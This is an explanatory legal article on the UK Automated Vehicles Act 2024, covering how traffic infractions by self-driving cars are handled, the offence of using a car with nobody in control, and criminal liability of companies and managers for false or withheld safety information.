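A camera photographs the car at 37 mph, and the police write to its registered keeper to ask who was driving. Section 49 treats the woman with the book as the driver, so she should give her own name and then claim the immunity. If she proves that the feature was engaged, she has no further part in the case.

The Act does not itself require the police to pass the case on, but section 40 lets ministers make regulations that oblige police forces, councils and Transport for London to report incidents. The regulations can cover only incidents that might justify enforcement, and they may limit the duty to cases where the Secretary of State asks. The Department also expects companies to disclose infractions in their regular reports. Its Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) will probably do most of the regulator's work.

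Section 39 requires "effective and proportionate" arrangements for looking into reported incidents, and the Department for Transport has said that some infractions will not be investigated and some investigations will not lead to a sanction. If the regulator investigates, it can demand the car's logs and the map it was using. It can also require the company to produce an engineer for interview, even if the engineer has left the company or lives abroad.

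The outcome depends on what the regulator finds in the logs. If a branch was hiding the sign and only one car has misread the limit, the regulator would probably record the incident and talk to the company. If instead the council lowered the limit from 40 mph to 30 mph in March, the company never updated its map, and 400 of its cars have driven down the street too fast since then, a single notice can cover all 400 occasions.

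Schedule 1 of the Act requires the regulator to send the company a *notice of intent* before issuing an order, setting out the proposed terms and the reasons for them, and to consider the company's reply. The regulator might then order the company to correct a map by a certain date and also impose a penalty. If the company missed the date, the regulator could impose a separate penalty for that failure and add a further sum for each day it continued.

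The penalty is not automatic, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission did not want it to be. They wanted the regulator and the company to concentrate on finding out what had happened and making the cars safer. Human drivers also benefit from some discretion. In England, someone caught at 37 mph in a 30 mph zone can usually take a speed awareness course and avoid the fine and penalty points. But drivers can look up the speeds at which the police offer a course, while companies have only the Department's list of factors that the regulator will weigh, which include the severity of the incident, its cause, whether it has happened before and the company's record.

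### The empty car

Suppose the woman's car is authorised only for use with a user-in-charge. One evening she sleeps in the back seat while it drives. The next morning she gets out at the station and sends it home empty. Both times she commits an offence under section 34B of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which was added by section 53 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

A person commits this offence by using a vehicle on a road, or causing or permitting someone else to use it, while nobody is in a position to control it. The only exception is a journey that a licensed no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator oversees, with an authorised NUIC feature engaged whenever nobody is in that position.

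The Commissions had recommended an offence of being carried without a user-in-charge and had considered the empty car separately. That offence would apply to the woman asleep in the back but not to the woman at the station, whose car is carrying nobody. Section 34B covers both women. It may be less effective against a friend dozing beside the woman in the back, since courts do not normally regard an ordinary passenger as "using" a car.

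It is a defence to prove that the accused did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that nobody was in a position to control the vehicle, or that the authorised feature or the licensed oversight was missing. This protects a customer who books a driverless taxi on the day the operator's licence lapses, if she counts as using the vehicle. The operator is also a "person" in law, but it would struggle to prove that it did not know its own licence had lapsed.

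However, a suspension could catch an operator by surprise, because it normally takes effect when the regulator's notice reaches the ASDE, which may be a different company. An operator with empty cars on the road at that moment immediately meets the definition of the offence, and its defence lasts only until it ought to have heard about the suspension. The regulator can avoid this by setting a later start time in the notice, unless the fault is too dangerous to delay the suspension.

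The maximum sentence under section 34B is two years' imprisonment. Section 34C raises it to five years if the vehicle causes serious injury and to life if it causes death, the same scale as for using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. Section 34C does not expressly require the vehicle to have driven badly. However, in *R v Hughes* (2013), the Supreme Court held that for a similar offence, causing death while driving uninsured, some fault in the driving must have contributed to the death. If courts read section 34C in the same way, they will have to find fault in the software's driving before they can convict the person using the vehicle.

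### Objections

Parliament wrote the driving offences for people, and they fit software imperfectly. A human who does 33 mph in a 30 mph zone has usually let her attention slip, but a company might program thousands of cars to commit the same infraction so that they match the surrounding traffic. Software can also cause trouble in ways that barely resemble an offence. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard evidence of hesitant vehicles, unexpected manoeuvres and "disjointed interactions with emergency services".

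The offence of careless driving is broad enough to cover some of this, since a careful driver does not hesitate in front of an ambulance. Even without an infraction, the regulator can vary or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test, and section 38 requires a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform in general. The human rules are also worth keeping because pedestrians and other drivers need to predict what a car will do. The objection is persuasive against using infractions as the main measure of safety, but the Act does not require the regulator to do this.

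The regulator's dependence on the company's own data is a more serious weakness. The Department accepts that the scheme "relies heavily" on information from the companies, and in its call for evidence it asked how a company might determine that one of its cars had committed an infraction. This is hard because the car's records can contain the same error that caused the infraction. If the software wrongly took the limit to be 40 mph, the log will show a car driving lawfully at 37 mph, and the company may report nothing. Self-reporting will therefore tend to miss infractions caused by the software misinterpreting the road.

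Outside sources can fill part of the gap. The regulator may receive reports from the police, councils, vehicle owners and members of the public, and it can obtain a warrant to search the premises of a company that does not cooperate. Companies also risk prosecution if they mislead the regulator. But a company that sincerely believes a false log has not lied, and fixed cameras cover very little of the road network. Routinely checking the logs against official speed limits would help more. Ministers could make this easier by using their power under the Act to require traffic authorities to publish their restrictions in digital form.

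The Secretary of State also has a conflict of interest, because the role involves both authorising vehicles and sanctioning the companies behind them. The VCA is likely to have a part in both jobs. Regulators who find a type of car unsafe may be admitting that they should never have approved it. The same department also promotes the industry, which it estimates could be worth up to £42 billion by 2035. The Commissions discussed in their report whether one regulator should handle both authorisation and later supervision. One advantage of combining them is that the people who assessed a car's safety case are well placed to understand why it failed.

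Ministers could reduce the conflict by transferring the power to issue notices and penalties to the traffic commissioners, who license bus and lorry operators at arm's length from the Department. The Act allows this, but the Secretary of State would keep the power to suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Independent inspectors will also investigate some incidents to find causes without assigning blame, and the Department plans a firewall to stop the regulator from obtaining their evidence. Companies may therefore speak more freely to the inspectors, but if that evidence revealed a flaw that the VCA had missed, the regulator would have to find it independently or wait for the inspectors' published report.

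## When a company or its staff can be prosecuted

Because the regulator depends heavily on companies for information, Part 1 of the Act makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold information it has required. Part 1 does not make it a crime to deploy a car that drives badly.

### The argument for regulation over prosecution

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended this approach for reasons that amount to a four-step argument:

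1. Criminal punishment should depend on fault.
2. When a car drives itself badly, neither the software nor the user-in-charge is at fault for the driving.
3. Prosecuting the company for each infraction would discourage it from being open about mistakes, and the industry needs that openness to make cars safer.
4. Regulation fails if the company misleads the regulator, so the criminal law should punish that.

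The law does not apply the principle about fault consistently. Speeding is a strict liability offence, and Parliament could have made companies guilty of it on the same basis. The principle is more persuasive for serious offences. In their 2020 consultation paper, the Commissions reported that courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. If a company committed an equivalent offence whenever its car killed someone, courts would have to convict it even when the car had worked as intended.

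A company may be to blame for testing a self-driving car carelessly, although the software cannot be at fault and a user who is allowed to read a book is rarely to blame for the driving. The Commissions accepted this and left gross carelessness to existing offences such as corporate manslaughter. They were wary of a new offence based on negligence because jurors who know that something has gone wrong may assume that somebody must have been careless.

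The evidence for the Commissions' prediction about openness is mixed. After a court convicted a hospital doctor of gross negligence manslaughter over a child's death, a review for the General Medical Council found that many doctors felt "unfairly vulnerable" to criminal and regulatory proceedings after a mistake. That supports the Commissions, but it also suggests that a large regulatory penalty could make people secretive. In aviation, an industry known for reporting its mistakes, the Civil Aviation Authority brought 163 prosecutions between 2005 and 2013 and won all but 14. Companies can apparently be open about mistakes even when they risk prosecution, at least if they know what will get them prosecuted.

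The case for punishing deception is easier to make. Volkswagen installed software that made its diesel cars behave differently in emissions tests, and a developer of self-driving software could cheat in a similar way. Of the 73 respondents to the Commissions' proposals for new offences, 49 agreed and only one disagreed outright. However, a company can commit the offences that Parliament created without meaning to deceive anyone.

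### False, withheld and destroyed information

Section 24 creates three offences, none yet in force. An authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) or a no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety. It also commits an offence if it fails to provide safety information that a regulation or formal notice requires. Both offences also apply to companies seeking either role. Anyone who destroys, suppresses or alters required safety information to keep accurate information from the regulator commits the third offence.

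Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a "reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum sentence is five years' imprisonment, though a court can only fine a company. Failing to comply with a notice requiring information or an interview carries a maximum of two years under section 20.

A company might hide a bad test result in thousands of pages of data. It would still have provided the result for the purposes of section 24, although a prosecutor could argue that a positive summary on the first page was misleading. The Commissions considered making it an offence to submit badly organised safety information, but decided that the regulator should send it back instead.

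If a company discovers after authorisation that wet road markings confuse its cars, it is unclear whether it could lawfully wait for the regulator to ask. The Commissions decided against a general duty to volunteer such discoveries, because it would be difficult to say when a suspicion had become knowledge. They expected the regulator to ask regularly whether the company knew of any safety concerns. Under section 24, withholding information is an offence only if a regulation or notice requires the company to provide it. Section 14 lets ministers include a continuing duty to disclose safety concerns in the authorisation requirements, but they have not yet made those requirements.

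### Who needs a guilty mind

| Accused | What the prosecution must prove about the accused's mind | Due diligence defence |
|---|---|---|
| Company that gives false information or withholds required information | Nothing | Yes |
| Anyone who destroys, suppresses or alters information | Intention to keep accurate information from the regulator | No |
| Senior manager | Consent or connivance | No |
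| Nominated individual | Nothing | Yes, based on the individual's own precautions |

Several companies wanted the prosecution to have to prove knowledge or intent. The Commissions instead followed the regulations on medicines, reasoning that it is hard to prove what one employee knew and harder still to prove what an organisation knew. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. In practice, the offence punishes carelessness about information. A court deciding whether the precautions were good enough may be just as prone to hindsight as the juries that worried the Commissions.

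Under section 27, a senior manager is guilty if the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24 and the manager consented to it or connived in it. Connivance includes deliberately avoiding knowledge of the offence. The Commissions first proposed making neglect enough, but the developer Five AI pointed out that a finance director might know nothing about safety. The section covers anyone with a significant role in decisions about how the company manages the relevant activities, so a head of safety who is not a director can be liable. Junior employees who merely go along with the deception are not guilty under section 27, because the Commissions thought it was too much to expect them to resist their managers.

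Section 15 allows ministers to require each company to name a *nominated individual*, who is responsible for the information it gives the regulator. If the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, this person is also guilty under section 26, unless they prove their own due diligence. When deciding whether the individual is guilty, the court must ignore the company's due diligence defence under section 26(3), so the individual can be guilty even if the company is not.

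If a company has a thorough system for checking test data, but the nominated individual signs a false statement without using that system, the company might well prove due diligence while the individual could not. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords quashed a supermarket chain's conviction on similar grounds. A store manager had failed to check what was on the shelves, but he was not senior enough for his failure to count as the company's.

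An individual can remain liable after the company is acquitted, which is fair if the individual was the careless one. But this is harsher than the Commissions' explanation of their proposal suggested, because they assumed that the company's guilt would be established first. The Department for Transport says that section 26(3) sets the company's defence aside because that defence applies to companies and not to individuals. This explains why the individual needs a separate defence, but not why the individual should remain liable after the acquittal.

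### The night-time tests

Section 25 creates an aggravated offence, with a maximum of 14 years' imprisonment, that applies when someone dies or is seriously injured. Ordinary causation would be hard to prove because years may pass between a false statement and a crash. The Commissions gave the example of a company that runs two tests at night, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian. Both show that the car's sensors work poorly in the dark. The company suppresses the results, and one of its cars later hits a tree at night, killing the people inside.

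Suppose a regulation required the company to provide the results, so that withholding them was an offence under section 24. The prosecution must then show that:

- the results would have disclosed a "heightened risk" of a dangerous incident "of a particular kind", meaning that a reasonable person would have perceived a greater risk after seeing them;
- a vehicle with the same feature engaged was later involved in an incident of that kind; and
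- someone died or suffered serious injury as a result of the incident.

The prosecution does not have to prove that, if the company had been honest, the regulator would have refused authorisation or the crash would not have happened. It also doesn't matter that the tests involved a cyclist and a pedestrian rather than a tree, if the court regards all three incidents as examples of sensors missing obstacles in the dark.

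The rule also protects the company in some cases where an ordinary causation test might not. If the same car kills someone at noon, the company has not committed the aggravated offence, even if the regulator would have kept the car off the road if it had seen the results. The company also has a defence if it proves that its original offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk, for example because it had replaced the sensors before the crash.

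Much will depend on how broadly courts define a "kind" of incident. If a company concealed its car's poor night vision, and the car hit a tree at night because a tyre burst, a prosecutor could still call it a night-time collision with an obstacle. The defence would say the relevant kind was a collision caused by poor night vision. The Law Commissions' example assumed that the concealed problem caused the crash, but section 25 does not expressly require this.

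The Commissions considered the aggravated offence equivalent to causing death by dangerous driving, which then had a maximum sentence of 14 years. Causing death by dangerous driving now carries a maximum of life imprisonment, including for a user-in-charge whose obviously loose ladder kills a motorcyclist. A manager whose concealment of test results leads to a death faces a lower maximum sentence.

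Parliament kept a more conventional test of causation in section 22B of the Road Traffic Act for outsiders who interfere with a vehicle or the road. If a man paints over a stop sign and a self-driving car then kills someone at the junction, the prosecution must prove that his act was deliberate and obviously dangerous, that it caused the car to commit a traffic infraction, and that the infraction caused the death. It need not prove that he wanted to hurt anyone. But if he hid the sign so well that a careful human would also have driven on, the car may not have committed an infraction, and prosecutors would have to consider manslaughter instead. Section 22B does not apply in Scotland, where the common law already covers this conduct.

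### A flaw that nobody hid

Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian in dark clothing because its software recognises such people too late. If the company had told the regulator about this weakness and given accurate figures, and the regulator authorised the car anyway, the company has not committed an offence under section 24 or 25.

If the company never discovered the flaw, it had no results to withhold. It may still have told the regulator, falsely, that the car detects pedestrians reliably at night. The prosecution would not have to prove that the company knew the claim was false, and the company would have to show that it had taken all reasonable precautions to check. But if the company accurately reported that it had run only 50 night tests and claimed nothing more, it probably committed no offence under section 24, even if 50 tests were far too few. The regulator should have noticed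 the problem and refused authorisation.

Prosecutors could still use the general criminal law against a company that was honest but careless. The Commissions thought the most suitable existing offence was potentially a breach of section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, which requires employers to avoid exposing the public to risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The offence does not require a death or a guilty mind, and the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. However, the Commissions noted that prosecutors rarely use it for road traffic and that the maximum prison sentence is only two years.

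A company commits corporate manslaughter, or corporate homicide in Scotland, if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care. The way senior management organises those activities must be a substantial element of the breach. This is easier to prove in a small company whose directors make the day-to-day decisions, and most of the companies convicted have been small or medium-sized.

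Gross negligence manslaughter applies to individuals in England and Wales and requires a serious and obvious risk of death that was reasonably foreseeable. In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who missed a boy's fatal condition because she had not properly examined the back of his eyes. The court held that foreseeability depends on what the accused knew at the time, not on what she would have known if she had done her job. An engineer who never ran night tests could rely on the same reasoning.

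The Commissions found other gaps. Four of the eight existing offences they reviewed apply only when someone dies. Fraud covers lies to a regulator but requires dishonesty. Prosecutors also usually had to prove the guilty mind of someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind", and in a large company such people are often far removed from the work that went wrong.

Parliament has since narrowed this last gap. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, a company is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, according to Osborne Clarke's *Business crime*. An earlier version of the rule covered only economic crimes such as fraud, according to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. If a director deletes the night-test results to deceive the regulator, the company is now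 guilty of the destruction offence too. But the rule applies only if a senior manager has committed an offence, so the mens rea gap remains where many engineers each made a small mistake.

French law is stricter with manufacturers than British law. An ordinance of April 2021 added article L123-2 to the Highway Code. Under it, if an automated system kills or injures someone while driving within its conditions of use, the manufacturer is criminally liable for unintentional killing or injury if a court finds it at fault. Ordinary carelessness can be enough, so the company that ran only 50 night tests might stand trial in France for the death itself, while a homicide charge in Britain would require a gross breach. Neither country would convict a company over a flaw that careful engineers could not have found.

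### The demand for punishment

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but nobody deserves the punishment. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) includes similar complaints from members of the public about driverless taxis in San Francisco. One person objected that nobody is punished when such a car kills, and added, "At least a drunk driver will be charged with a crime." Comments like this show that some people feel strongly about the issue, but they don't show how many people do.

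When a car kills someone despite its maker's best efforts, the maker is more like a careful driver who hits a child running into the road, whom the law doesn't punish, than a drunk driver, who chose to drink and drive. Sparing a company or its staff from prosecution is harder to justify when somebody was careless. A driver who kills through a moment's inattention can go to prison for up to five years for causing death by careless driving, but the Act has no equivalent offence for a programmer whose inattention kills. The Commissions argue that safety improves faster when people can admit to such mistakes, which may be right but will not satisfy every bereaved family.

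Section 25 exists partly to satisfy the wish for punishment. Five AI and another developer, Mobileye, argued that a sentence should not depend on whether a concealed risk happened to kill someone. The Bar Council agreed that making sentences depend on this was irrational, but called the irrationality "part of our natural human moral compass". The Commissions wanted the death to be part of the charge so that the victim would be central to the trial. They also hoped a specific offence would reduce the pressure to bring manslaughter charges.

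Danaher warned that the same pressure could lead people to punish scapegoats. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors did not charge the company, citing a lack of evidence (*Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

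The nominated individual could become a scapegoat. Section 25 applies to any "person" who has committed the relevant offence under section 24, which appears to include someone guilty only because of section 26. If so, a nominated individual could face up to 14 years in prison without proof that they knew the information was false. The Commissions defended putting the burden of proof on the accused by citing a 2002 case that upheld a similar rule in health and safety law, but the offence in that case carried only a fine at the time.

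The Commissions would reply that the nominated individual is responsible for information, not for how the car drives. This person knows what checks they made and can keep records of them, while a prosecutor would struggle to prove which checks they didn't make. Parliament also required the individual's consent to being nominated. However, an employee may find it hard to refuse, and consent does not give them the authority to demand data from other departments. The Commissions expected the regulator to reject a nominee who was too junior. Section 15 does not require this, so ministers would have to add the requirement in the regulations.
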